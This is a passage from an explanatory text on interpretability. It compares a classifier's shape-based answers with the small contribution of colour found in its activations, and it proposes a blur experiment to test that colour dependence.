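| Square | 4.7% | 0.7% |

The model's answers all follow shape, but colour contributes to each one. Setting colour to its midpoint would raise the probability for a red three-lobed object from 95.3% to 98.2%. The findings "three-lobed" and "mostly shape, with some colour" are therefore both correct, since the first describes the model's answers on these images and the second describes how it reaches them.

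This account makes a prediction that the experimenter didn't test with the sixteen kinds of image. If blur reduces the contribution of shape from 4 to 0.5, the model should answer "no" to a blurred red three-lobed object, which has log-odds of −0.5, and "yes" to a blurred blue square, which has log-odds of +0.5. If the experimenter finds this pattern in new photographs, she has used the activations to find a real dependence on colour that her original test images were too clear to show. If the model keeps following shape even when the lobes are barely visible, she should re-examine her colour direction, which may overlap with shape or work only at strengths that no picture produces.
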